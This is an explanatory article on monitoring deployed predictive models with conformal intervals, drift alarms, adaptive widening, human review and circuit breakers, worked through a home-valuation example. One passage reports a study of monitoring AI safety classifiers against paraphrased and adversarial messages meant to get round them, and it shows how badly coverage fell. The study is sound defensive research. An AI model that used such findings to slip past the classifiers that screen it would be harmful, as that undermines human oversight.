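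glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library, works through a similar case. An AI model checks 100 conversations a week for invented facts, and people review 20 of them. The simulated rate of invented facts is 28%, with an alarm limit of 30%. A new confidence interval each week raised false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the prediction-powered monitor raised none.

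In a second simulation, the share of conversations containing invented facts began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The monitor raised the alarm in week 38, when the share was about 55%. Much of the delay arose because the monitor tested the average rate since the start, which didn't pass 30% until week 25. The tutorial also sets the confidence level at 70%, which allows up to a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter monitor would have taken longer.

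### Alarms on inputs alone

Inputs arrive without delay. On the day it values a home, the firm knows the home's size, age and location, the model's estimate and the width of the interval. If the latest homes differ from the ones it used to set the margins, the firm can raise an alarm the same week.

Solozobov tested such alarms on 590,540 online card payments made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and divided the rest into five monitoring periods. Three kinds of indicator needed no outcomes: the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of 52 input features, and the model's uncertainty. A formula combined them with the age and completeness of the known outcomes into a score for the quality of the evidence. Solozobov then altered the data in three ways and counted a change as detected if this evidence score fell more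 than 0.05 below its value for the unaltered data.

| Change | Did the inputs change? | Periods in which the indicators detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the features (covariate drift) | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the features and 3–30% of labels reversed (mixed drift) | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, so that the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2% | No | 0 of 5 |

In the last period of the third test, the evidence score was 0.294, the same as for the unaltered data. A version of the score that used the true outcomes was 0.008, compared with 0.167 for the unaltered data.

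The two perfect results are less impressive than they look. The added noise was so large that a standard measure of change in the features reached more than 50 times its alert level. In practice, an operator has no unaltered copy of the same data to compare against. An alarm also did not mean that the model had become worse. In the first period, the noisy features already triggered detection, but the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines missed frauds and wrongly flagged payments, was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

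Solozobov also simulated outcome delays of 30 to 180 days. Without any drift, the evidence score fell from 0.51 with a 30-day delay to 0.04 with a 180-day delay. When the link between inputs and outcomes changed, it fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The formula for the score assumes that the freshness of evidence declines by about 2% a day, so these figures reflect that assumption and don't measure how quickly real evidence loses its value.

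### Why no input alarm can catch every failure

Suppose mortgage rates jump and every home sells for 12% less. The flat that the firm values at $400,000 now sells for $352,000, below its interval of $360,000 to $440,000. Its floor area and address have not changed, so the model still produces the same estimate and interval.

Suppose the firm values the same homes in the same order in two markets, but prices are normal in the first and 12% lower in the second. A monitor that uses only the homes' features receives identical data in both, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If it has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first market, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting the failure in the second. More data of this kind or a better test can't change this. Monitoring the model's own confidence doesn't help either, because the model calculates it from the same features.

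The firm can shrink the blind spot by recording more inputs. If it adds the current mortgage rate, it can see a jump in rates. The blind spot remains for any cause it hasn't recorded, such as a new flight path or a sudden dislike of city centres. Fraud is a harder case, because criminals have a reason to make their payments look ordinary. Some researchers try to detect a changed link between inputs and outcomes by watching where classifiers disagree or become unsure. Solozobov objects that this works only if the change affects the classifiers' behaviour, which a careful fraudster can avoid.

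### Faster tests for changed inputs

Within these limits, input alarms have become faster. A conditional conformal martingale compares each new value with a fixed reference set, so its signal doesn't fade as a standard martingale's does when new values join the record. Because a finite reference set only approximates normal conditions, the method makes a small deduction from the score with each bet to allow for the error. Over a long quiet period these deductions lower the score, so it takes longer to recover once something changes.

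Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, reduce this delay. Like Farran, they split the initial dollar among all possible starting dates, but they give late dates larger shares than Farran does. A bet that starts after 10,000 observations has to grow by a factor of about 24 million to raise the alarm on its own, compared with two billion under Farran's formula. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and that no monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid growth of that order.

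Their largest test used a classifier's uncertainty about each image. The monitor had 1,000 reference images and then received up to 8,000 clean ones before the images became badly corrupted. The test covered 15 kinds of corruption, with ten runs of each. When the corruption began after 8,000 clean images, the new method needed a median of 51 corrupted images to raise the alarm, compared with 245 for the earlier conditional method. It detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while both older methods detected none that quickly. The false-alarm rate stayed below the intended 5%.

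The home-buying firm makes 51 valuations in half a week. If it began to value a very different kind of home, this method could warn it almost nine weeks before the first sale. However, the method would also react to a harmless change and miss a fall in prices that left the valuations unchanged. The firm could track its pricing errors instead, but it learns these only when the homes sell.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) directly compares input alarms with lost coverage. Safety classifiers screen the messages that people send to AI systems, scoring each one for harmfulness. Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of change, including paraphrased requests and text designed to fool a classifier. Repeating each combination 20 times with each of two window lengths gave 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless messages followed by 300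 altered ones, most of them harmful. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raised the alarm when the two distributions differed too much.

In 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none in a parallel run without the change. In the other 106 runs it also raised an alarm, but either too early or in the parallel run as well. With the shorter window, successful detections took 39.7 messages on average.

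The speed of the alarm was a poor guide to how much coverage fell. Text designed to fool a classifier triggered the alarm for Text-Moderation after an average of 25 messages, although the coverage of that classifier's 90% prediction sets rose by two percentage points. Paraphrased requests triggered the alarm for Llama Guard only after 70 messages, although its coverage fell from 89% to about 18%. The test also made the changes unusually easy to detect, because harmful messages replaced harmless ones.

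Leong then tried to restore coverage without new outcomes by reweighting past cases to resemble the new messages, as WATCH does. This did very little for three of the four classifiers. The model that calculated the weights separated old messages from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old message the same minimum weight. For Llama Guard, coverage on paraphrased requests rose by 1.5 points. When Leong condensed the thousands of numbers describing each message to 32 before reweighting, Llama Guard's coverage on a set of real attempts to get round safety rules rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not try this on the paraphrased requests.

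Ordinary variation in the inputs also caused false alarms. One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when it received a mixture of harmless messages that included code, creative writing and long conversations. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. The home-buying firm would similarly need reference data from every season, or it might raise an alarm each spring, when more family houses come on the market.

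The firm can still use an input alarm to choose which outcomes to collect. Suppose the alarm shows a change in the houses, which make up 20 of each week's 100 valuations. The firm could appraise all 20 houses and a random 20 of the 80 flats, at the same cost as before. If coverage for houses had fallen to 70%, the firm could expect to detect the fall in two or three weeks, even after allowing for the appraisers' own errors. To calculate coverage for all homes, it would have to give each appraised flat four times the weight of a house.

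## Widening the intervals automatically

When too many recorded outcomes fall outside their intervals, the mildest fallback is to keep issuing intervals but make them wider. Bank supervisors do something similar when they apply a capital multiplier to a bank's VaR. The home-buying firm makes automatic offers only on homes with narrow intervals, so widening the intervals also means fewer automatic offers and more homes for a person to review.

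### A fixed multiplier

The simplest method multiplies every margin by the same number. To choose this multiplier, the firm divides the error on each recent sale by the margin it issued for that home, then sorts the ratios as it would sort errors in the four-step conformal method. With 99 recent sales and a 90% target, the multiplier is the 90th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 1.28, the margin for the flat rises from $40,000 to $51,200.

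If errors follow a bell curve, multiplying the interval widths by 1.28 restores 90% coverage after a fall to 80%. The multiplier is 1.14 after a fall to 85% and 1.59 after a fall to 70%. Real pricing errors are often more extreme than a bell curve implies, so the firm should rely on the sorted ratios instead.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, tested a version of this on share prices. Each day they forecast a stock's volatility and set the width of the interval from the relative errors of the previous 1,250 trading days, or about five years. A record that long changes slowly, and the intervals for Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, failed during the 2008 financial crisis. A shorter record would have responded sooner but made the multiplier noisier.

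A multiplier also makes the intervals wider than necessary when estimates are consistently too high. Suppose prices fall and the firm's estimates are $48,000 too high on average, while the spread of the errors stays the same. To restore 90% coverage around the old estimates, the firm needs a margin of about $79,000. Half of the extra width lies above the estimate, where almost no homes now sell. If the firm lowered its estimates by $48,000 instead, the original margin of $40,000 would be enough.

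Robots have the same problem when a damaged tyre or a strong wind pushes their prediction errors in one direction. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) periodically refits the shape of the prediction region as well as its size. In three robotic settings, its regions were smaller than those of methods that adjust only the size, and coverage stayed on target.

### Adaptive conformal inference

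Gibbs and Candès proposed to adjust the width after every outcome. In their method, adaptive conformal inference, the firm keeps a working miss rate, which starts at the target of 10% and determines which past error sets the margin. After each outcome, the firm updates it:

new working rate = old working rate + step size × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Suppose for now that each home sells before the firm values the next one, and that the first three sales are all misses:

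| | Working rate | Past error that sets the next margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.100 | 90th of 99 | $40,000 |
| After one miss | 0.055 | 95th of 99 | $47,000 |
| After two misses | 0.010 | 99th of 99 | $63,000 |
| After three misses | −0.035 | None is large enough | Infinite |

A working rate of −0.035 requires an interval that contains the outcome more than 100% of the time. No past error is large enough to provide one, so the interval has to be infinite. The next outcome is therefore certain to be a hit, which raises the working rate to −0.030. With 99 past errors, the firm issues nine infinite intervals before the rate is back at 0.010 and the largest past error can set the width again. If there are no further misses, the working rate returns to 0.10 after 27 hits. The firm then has three misses in 30 sales, which is the promised 10%.

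### The long-run guarantee

The working rate at any time depends only on how many misses there have been:

working rate = 0.10 − 0.05 × (misses so far − 10% of outcomes so far)

It can never fall below −0.05, because a miss is impossible once it is negative and a single miss lowers it by less than 0.05. It can't exceed 1.05 either, because above 1 the interval is empty and certain to miss. The number of misses therefore can't move far from 10% of the outcomes. For a starting rate α₁, a step size γ and T outcomes, Gibbs and Candès prove that

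|realised miss rate − target| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the firm's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. This is 0.076 after 250 outcomes and 0.019 after 1,000, so the realised miss rate must be between 2.4% and 17.6% after 250 outcomes and between 8.1% and 11.9% after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the bound would hold even if an opponent chose every sale price to make the intervals miss.

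Most of this allowance is for too few misses. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) gives a tighter limit on too many misses. For the firm, this limit is three more than 10% of the outcomes, however long the system runs, so the firm would have at most 28 misses in its first 250 sales and 103 in its first 1,000.

### What a correct average leaves out

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual conformal one, because it applies only to the average over the whole stream of outcomes. Any single interval may be much too narrow. Fang proves that, without assumptions about how the data will change, a method can avoid this only by issuing infinite intervals. The firm has to issue its interval before it knows the price, and the market could turn at that moment, with nothing in the past data to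 distinguish that day from an ordinary one.

The average can also be right because opposite errors cancel. If the firm issues 50 intervals with 80% coverage and then 50 with 100% coverage, average coverage is 90%, though both batches missed the 90% target. Gibbs and Candès (2022) discuss this criticism of their method, which other researchers had raised, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*. The working rate may swing above and below the right value, so that wide intervals make up for earlier misses. By then the firm may have bought homes based on the narrow intervals.

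The guarantee also does not apply to any particular segment. In the earlier example, the intervals hold for only 70% of houses, but overall coverage is still 90%, so the working rate stays roughly the same. If coverage for houses gets worse, the firm widens the intervals for flats too. It could keep a separate working rate for houses, but with eight house sales a week it would take 31 weeks to collect 250 outcomes, and even then the limit would be 7.6 percentage points.

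Finally, an infinite interval counts as a hit under the guarantee. In the example with three misses in 30 sales, nine intervals were infinite. The other 21 had three misses, so the coverage of the intervals the firm could use was 18/21, or 86%.

### How widening hides a failing model

The limit of three extra misses makes the tests from earlier sections nearly useless on the adjusted intervals. In a window of 100 sales, the amber zone begins at 15 misses, but an adaptive system can't have more than 13 in its first 100 sales, even if its valuations are random numbers. The betting score that tests a miss rate of 10% against 15% can't rise above about 3.4, so it never reaches the alarm threshold of 20. Later windows can contain more misses if they follow a long run of hits, because the hits raise the working rate and narrow the intervals. But a model that gets worse gradually may never trigger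 either test.

The next table shows where the firm's system would settle after a lasting fall in the coverage of its original intervals, if errors follow a bell curve and the firm keeps the same list of past errors.

| Coverage of the original intervals | Realised coverage after adjustment | Average working rate (approximate) | Margin for the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.100 | $40,000 |
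| 85% | 90% | 0.060 | $45,700 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.035 | $51,300 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.009 | $63,500 |

A dashboard that shows only realised coverage would look the same in all four cases. The breaker therefore also needs thresholds for interval width, the working rate, and the share of intervals that are infinite or withheld. In the last row, a firm with only 99 past errors would keep switching between intervals based on its largest past error and infinite ones, so the share of infinite intervals would be the clearest sign of trouble.

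These thresholds have to allow for ordinary variation. With a sound model, the working rate has a standard deviation of about 0.047 if the step size is 0.05, and about 0.015 if it is 0.005. A single reading of 0.035 is therefore unremarkable with the larger step, but with the smaller one it is more than four standard deviations below the target, and the firm should investigate.

The firm can also keep calculating the original interval for each home and run its tests on that, while the software uses the adjusted interval to determine whether to make an offer. The tests then show whether the model still works, and the thresholds from the earlier sections apply unchanged. The firm only has to add one more entry to the log for each home.

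### Choosing the step size

In their stock-market test, Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005, so each miss lowers the working rate by only 0.0045. Starting from 0.10, it takes 23 misses in a row to produce an infinite interval. The widths are much steadier, but the guarantee is weaker. After 1,000 outcomes, the limit on the difference between the realised miss rate and the target is 0.181 instead of 0.019, and the system can have up to 21 extra misses instead of three.

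The smaller step was enough for share prices. Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over two-year periods for 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae, and the adaptive intervals performed well for all of them. For the four stocks they show in detail, coverage stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a 10% rate. They chose those four because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, so the comparison exaggerates the typical benefit.

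The best step size depends on how fast the data are changing, which the operator doesn't know. One solution is to run several versions with different step sizes in parallel and give more weight to those that have performed well. AgACI weights each version by its performance over its entire history, which Gibbs and Candès found can make it slow to react when a long stable period ends abruptly. Their own method, DtACI, gives recent outcomes more weight. It adapted well to changes in the data when they tested it on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts. DtACI still has two settings to choose, but they found that one pair of values worked in a wide range of conditions.

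Other methods adjust the margin itself, not the working rate. With a step of $5,000 and a 10% target, a miss widens the margin by $4,500 and a hit narrows it by $500. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani introduced in 2023, extends this rule using ideas from the controllers that keep industrial equipment at a steady temperature. It also adjusts the margin according to how far the total number of misses has exceeded the target, and it can add a forecast of the next error, for example to account for seasonal patterns.

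A new model version can disrupt any of these methods. If the new version changes how errors are measured, a working rate that suited the old one may be far too high or too low. Tumu and colleagues call the resulting loss of coverage "coverage shock". To reduce it, they recalculate recent errors with the new settings and rerun the updates on them before issuing the next interval.

### Updating when outcomes are late

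In reality the firm waits nine weeks after issuing an interval to see the sale, and a step size of 0.05 would then overcorrect badly. Suppose coverage falls from 90% to 70% today. For nine weeks the firm sees only sales from before the fall. After that, each week's 40 sales include 12 misses instead of 4, which lowers the working rate by 0.05 × 8 = 0.40. After the first such week, all new intervals are infinite. But for another eight weeks the firm still receives sales for intervals it issued earlier, and their misses lower the working rate to about −3.5.

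The first outcomes for infinite intervals arrive only then. They are all hits and raise the working rate by 0.20 a week, so the rate takes more than 17 weeks to return to zero. The firm has no finite intervals for about half a year in total. Hits from the infinite intervals then keep arriving for nine more weeks and push the working rate above 1, where the intervals are empty.

With a step size of 0.001, the same nine weeks of bad sales lower the working rate from 0.10 to 0.028. If errors follow a bell curve, new intervals would then have about 83% coverage, up from 70%, but this would be 18 weeks after coverage fell.

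Tu and Giesecke (2026) show in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* how delay weakens the long-run guarantee. For a version of the method that never issues infinite intervals, each extra round of delay adds 0.9 to the permitted number of extra misses when the target miss rate is 10%. The firm has about 360 sales pending, so with a step size of 0.001 the formula allows about 425 extra misses. That allowance would fall to 5% of all sales only after 8,500 sales, or about four years.

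When an outcome never arrives, the working rate does not change. The method therefore adjusts coverage only for the homes that sell. Tu and Giesecke prove that the observed outcomes provide no information about coverage in the other cases unless the firm assumes something about why those outcomes are missing.

### Recalibrating after a detected change

The firm can instead wait for evidence of a change and then replace its list of past errors. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) proposes DriftOCP, which does this automatically. The method keeps testing whether recent errors differ from earlier ones and uses the result to choose which past errors set the next margin.

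Liang and colleagues judge DriftOCP by a stricter standard than average coverage. For each interval, they take the absolute difference between its true probability of a hit, given the past data, and the target, then add up these differences. In the example with 50 intervals at 80% coverage and 50 at 100%, the average equals the 90% target, but the total is 100 × 0.10 = 10. They prove that DriftOCP keeps this total close to the lowest that any method could achieve, both for sudden changes and for gradual drift. The proof assumes that outcomes are independent of one another and arrive before the next forecast, and the firm's sales meet neither condition.

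Recalibration also leaves the firm with few errors to work with at first. For a finite 90% interval, it needs at least nine sales from after the change. The firm waits nine weeks for the first of these, then only about a day and a half for the rest. A margin based on so few errors would be very uncertain, so the firm should probably combine it with a temporary multiplier.

### A finite fallback

An infinite interval preserves the guarantee but gives the user no information. Tu and Giesecke replace it with a finite one in settings where an operator forecasts many related series, such as the electricity use of hundreds of households. For each household, their method uses the latest errors on other households, giving more weight to similar households, and keeps a separate working rate. When the working rate is too low for a finite interval, the margin becomes the largest of those errors.

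The method used the fallback for at most 3.8% of intervals on any data set, whatever share of the outcomes it received. The next table gives the results when it received all the outcomes. The target miss rate is 10%.

| Data | Intervals that used the fallback | Miss rate of those intervals | Miss rate of other intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly US stock returns | 1.2% | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Daily product sales | 2.3% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
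| Household electricity use | 2.4% | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Simulated data, hardest version | 0.7% | 19.4% | 7.7% |

The fallback worked well on the real data, but its intervals missed nearly twice as often as the target on the hardest simulated data. Any finite interval can miss, so the working rate no longer has a lower limit and the original proof fails. Tu and Giesecke's guarantee requires that the next error exceed the largest of the other errors less than 10% of the time. It did so in at most 0.4% of cases on the three real data sets and 1.8% on the simulated ones.

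Their results also show that coverage can be high overall but low for some products. When the method received only a fifth of the outcomes for product sales, ordinary conformal intervals had 90.4% coverage overall but only 58% for the worst-covered tenth of products. Tu and Giesecke's method raised coverage for that tenth to 85% and made the intervals 4% narrower on average. For household electricity, it raised coverage for the worst-covered tenth from 65% to 86% but made the intervals 17% wider.

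The home-buying firm could use the largest error among its recent sales in the same way. But those sales reflect valuations from nine weeks earlier, while Tu and Giesecke's method uses errors from the current period. If the market has just turned, even the firm's largest recent error may be too small.

### A guarantee that holds at every moment

Adaptive conformal inference limits the realised miss rate, which can be low by luck. Fang's method instead limits the average of the true miss probabilities. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, this average stays below the target at every moment from the start, however the data change.

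To achieve this, Fang adds a margin for luck to the number of misses used in the update. The method also holds a reserve, so that one more miss can never take the total above the permitted level. The reserve takes time to build up, so with a 10% target and the version of the margin that gave the narrowest intervals, the firm's first 154 intervals would be infinite. That is nearly four weeks of sales, even if every outcome arrived immediately.

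Fang simulated 10,000 outcomes with a target of 95% coverage, or a 5% miss probability. The data changed after outcome 4,000 and again after outcome 7,000. In a typical run, the average miss probability since the start peaked at 7.9% for split conformal prediction, 5.9% for adaptive conformal inference and 3.9% for Fang's method. Fang also tested versions that control the average over a recent window. The table shows how often each guarantee led to infinite intervals, which Fang calls abstentions, and the median width of the finite ones.

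| Method | Infinite, first 4,000 outcomes | Infinite, last 3,000 | Width, first 4,000 | Width, last 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 0% | 0% | 3.93 | 13.16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0% | 2% | 3.94 | 14.75 |
| Fang, average since the start | 16% | 3% | 4.21 | 15.07 |
| Fang, average over the latest half of the record | 46% | 7% | 4.91 | 16.64 |
| Fang, average over the last 500 outcomes | 96% | 96% | 5.19 | 18.70 |

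Once the reserve has built up, guaranteeing the average coverage since the start requires only slightly wider intervals. The finite intervals are 7% wider than those of adaptive conformal inference in the first period and 2% wider in the last. But average coverage over thousands of outcomes hardly changes during a bad week.

The window of 500 outcomes would be more useful to an operator who cares about recent performance, but with it the method almost stops issuing finite intervals. A 5% target permits 25 misses in 500 outcomes, and the allowance for chance alone is more than 25. The method can guarantee the target only by treating every finite interval as a possible miss, so it issues no more than about 25 of them in any 500. Fang concludes that a fixed window can give a meaningful guarantee only if the monitoring period is limited in advance. If the operator assumes a limit on the size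 or frequency of changes in the data, the method might be able to issue wide but finite intervals instead of infinite ones.

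## Escalating to people, switching automation off and restarting

Widening the intervals stops helping once they are too wide to support a decision. The home-buying firm then has four stronger fallbacks, from least to most severe: buying fewer homes, having people review its offers, switching to a simpler model or making no new automatic offers. In the examples below, 70 of the 100 weekly valuations have intervals narrow enough for an automatic offer, and owners accept 20 of these offers. Reviewers handle the other 30 valuations.

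### The four fallbacks

Lowering the exposure limit reduces the number or total value of homes the firm may buy automatically. At $400,000 a home, 20 purchases a week cost $8 million, so the firm spends $72 million in the nine weeks before it sees how one week's valuations turned out. Halving the limit halves that sum. The firm can reverse the cut within a day, so weak evidence, such as a miss count in the amber zone or an input alarm that outcomes can't yet confirm, is enough to justify it. The firm loses the profit on the purchases it gives up. The remaining offers are as inaccurate as before, and the overpriced ones may fill the smaller quota first because owners accept them most readily.

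Human review needs firmer evidence because each visit costs $500 and delays the offer. It makes sense when the intervals miss too often but a person can spot problems missing from the model's data, such as a damp cellar. It fails if hurried reviewers approve the model's figure without checking it, or if they rely on the same outdated sales as the model.

Handing a case over completely can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of software that uses a patient's vital signs and an expert who knows the patient's medical history. If each decides some of the cases alone, no decision uses both sources of information. A model that takes the expert's information as an extra input can do better. The firm could combine the two valuations by averaging them. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of $24,300, the appraiser's $15,000, and the two are independent,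 the best weighted average gives the model a weight of 28%, and its errors have a standard deviation of $12,800. But if the model's estimates have become $30,000 too high, that average is $8,300 too high. Until the firm knows what went wrong, the appraiser's own figure is safer.

A simpler backup model might take a home's last sale price and adjust it for the change in local prices since then. It is useful when the main model is faulty, for example because a new version processes floor areas incorrectly. The backup's intervals are wider, so fewer homes qualify for automatic offers. If the market changes direction, both models may fail at once, since both rely on past prices.

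The firm should therefore run the backup silently alongside the main model and check its record before relying on it. Li and Zhu distinguish between systems the data have not ruled out and systems the data have shown to meet their target. A backup with three misses in 20 silent predictions could well have a miss rate of 10%, but a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 3% to 38%.

The last fallback is to stop making new automatic offers. The firm does this only with strong evidence of failure, or when the outcome data break down and it can't measure coverage. It gives up all its profit from automation and still owns the $72 million of homes it bought while waiting.

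### Weighing a false stop against further losses

The firm can choose between these fallbacks with a simple rule. Let C be the weekly cost of using a fallback when the intervals are sound, and L the weekly loss from not using it when they have failed. If p is the probability that they have failed, the fallback is better on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + L)

Suppose the firm earns $8,000 on each home when its intervals are sound. After a failure, its estimates are $30,000 too high, so it loses $22,000 a home. Reviewing all 70 offers costs $35,000 a week, and the firm loses four of the 20 purchases because of the delay. After a failure, reviewers reduce the overpayment to $10,000 a home.

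| Weekly profit | Intervals sound | Intervals failed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | $160,000 | −$440,000 |
| Buy half as many homes | $80,000 | −$220,000 |
| Review all 70 offers | $93,000 | −$67,000 |
| Make no automatic offers | $0 | $0 |

Moving from automatic offers to review costs $67,000 a week if the intervals are sound and saves $373,000 a week if they have failed. Review is therefore better once p, the probability that they have failed, exceeds 67/(67 + 373), or 15%. By the same calculation, making no offers is better than review once p exceeds 58%.

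Buying half as many homes is never the best option on average, because its profit is always halfway between the profits from continuing and stopping. The firm might still choose this option if it could survive a loss of $220,000 a week but not $440,000, or if it couldn't find enough reviewers.

To use the rule, the firm has to turn its record of misses into a probability of failure. If errors follow a bell curve, estimates that are $30,000 too high raise the miss rate from 10% to 34%. About 28 of each week's 40 sales come from the group that receives automatic offers. If the firm initially put the chance of such a failure at one in 20, six misses among the 28 raise that probability to 8%, seven to 29% and eight to 65%. The firm should continue at six, review at seven and stop at eight. With an initial chance of one in 100, each of these counts would be one higher. They all assume that misses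 are independent.

Switching also has one-off costs. If hiring and training reviewers costs the firm $100,000, a one-week review is worthwhile only above 38%, but a ten-week review is worthwhile above 17.5%. The rule excludes losses on homes the firm has already bought, because stopping can't undo them.

### When people can check only 30 homes

The rule works only if the firm can find someone to review every offer. Suppose its staff can check only 30 homes a week. If the breaker sends them each week's 100 valuations, the backlog grows by 70 a week. After four weeks it would take more than nine weeks to clear, by which time many owners would have sold to someone else.

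A review is worth only what it adds to the best decision the firm could make without it. The 30 riskiest homes may therefore not be the best ones to review, because the firm can avoid their risk for free by making no offer. The next table gives invented figures for the expected profit per valuation after a partial failure, with the cost of review deducted.

| Type of home | Number a week | Automatic offer | Offer after review | Gain from review |
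|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats in large blocks | 50 | $2,000 | $1,800 | None |
| Older flats | 25 | −$1,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Houses | 15 | −$5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Unusual homes | 10 | −$15,000 | $500 | $500 |

The firm should review the 15 houses and 15 of the older flats. It can keep making automatic offers on flats in large blocks, and should make no offer on the remaining ten older flats and the ten unusual homes. This earns $182,500 a week. If it reviewed the unusual homes first, it would have to drop ten older flats from review and would earn $20,000 less.

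*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of waiting. Its system sends a language model's answer to a human expert only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra delay in the queue. Suppose an error costs the firm $10,000 and the model is right 90% of the time for a certain type of home, so the expected cost of an error is $1,000. If a review costs $500 and each waiting case costs $600 a week, a new case behind b others adds a waiting cost of about $20 × (b + 1), ignoring later arrivals. Review stops being worthwhile when 24 cases are waiting. For homes on which the model is right only 75% of the time, it remains worthwhile until 99 are waiting.

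In a test on medical exam questions, this method and one that ignored the queue did equally well when experts could answer each question before the next arrived. When experts were slower, the method that ignored the queue did much worse. But Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays constant, and the second assumption fails under the conditions that trip a breaker.

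Their system also gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the case to an expert. If early answers of a certain kind happened to be right, it could therefore accept all later ones and never get the feedback needed to correct the mistake. To prevent this, it uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, so more cases go to experts while evidence is scarce. The firm also lacks feedback on recent automatic offers, because sales take nine weeks. It could reserve five of its 30 reviews for randomly chosen flats that still receive automatic offers. Based on the table's figures, this would cost about $13,500 a week, mostly because the firm would have time to review fewer older flats.

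### Stopping one segment or everything

If the intervals fail for houses but hold for flats, the firm can stop automatic offers on houses alone. It buys 16 flats and four houses a week, so stopping offers on both would give up $128,000 a week on flats that it values correctly.

A partial stop is a mistake if the segments share the cause of the failure. A corrupted data feed or a jump in mortgage rates can affect flats as well, even if no misses have been recorded for them yet. Suppose that in half of past cases when house intervals failed, flat intervals failed too. With no other evidence about the flats, the firm should estimate a 50% probability that their intervals have failed, which is above the 15% at which review becomes worthwhile. If flats from the same weeks have already sold at prices inside their intervals, the probability is much lower.

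The firm should also keep the limit on flats where it was. Otherwise its buyers may spend on flats the money they had set aside for houses, and if the intervals for flats fail next, the loss will be larger.

### When stopping is dangerous

A home-buying firm can stop making offers, but an automated trader already holds positions, and selling them all at once could push prices against it. If it closes one side of a hedge before the other, its risk may rise for a while. The trader's circuit breaker should first block new positions and then reduce existing ones at a pace the market can absorb, while keeping hedges in place.

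For a patient in mid-treatment, giving no drug is also a medical decision. If software controls the dose of a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, switching off the pump could be more dangerous than giving a poorly chosen dose. It is safer to keep the pump running at a dose that a doctor approved beforehand and call a clinician immediately. The cost rule still applies, but the table's entry for doing nothing is no longer zero and may be the worst one.

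In such settings, unfamiliar inputs are a poor reason to stop. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the cart's movements looked very different from those in training, yet the pole stayed within the permitted 12 degrees. They therefore propose monitoring the safety condition itself. Their monitor predicts a car's path over the next few moments, adds a margin using adaptive conformal inference and raises an alarm if a collision is possible. In simulations with race cars, it gave timely warnings of most collisions, though it had error-free information about the map and the obstacles.

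### Gating a stock-ranking model on its recent record

Two 2026 studies tested a breaker on a model that ranks shares. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) used up to 100 US companies with links to AI. The model ranks them by expected return over the next 20 trading days, and the portfolio buys the top ten and bets against the bottom ten. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings measures how well the model worked, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. Each result arrives about a month after the prediction.

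The breaker, which Sanderink calls a gate, relies mainly on a weighted average of recent results. It subtracts smaller penalties for changes in the inputs and for disagreement with a second model, then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The strategy trades if the score is at least 0.2 and otherwise holds cash. Sanderink chose this threshold using data from 2016 to 2023 and kept it fixed for a test from January 2024 to February 2025.

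The next table divides all days in the period into four groups by gate score. A bad day is one on which the latest ranking with a known result had done no better than chance.

| Average gate score | Average rank correlation | Bad days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | −0.011 | 51.2% |
| 0.236 | 0.065 | 34.3% |
| 0.573 | 0.114 | 22.0% |
| 0.939 | 0.153 | 11.5% |

The gate was open on 1,171 of 2,218 days, and 80% of those were good days. But half of the 1,047 days when it was closed were also good. Even these figures overstate the gate's usefulness, because the gate averages the same past results that define a good day, and those results change slowly. The second study, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), compared the score with the results of rankings issued on the same day. For a random pair of one good and one bad day, the score was higher on the good day only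 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate can detect a long bad spell, but it is little help in predicting whether today's ranking will work.

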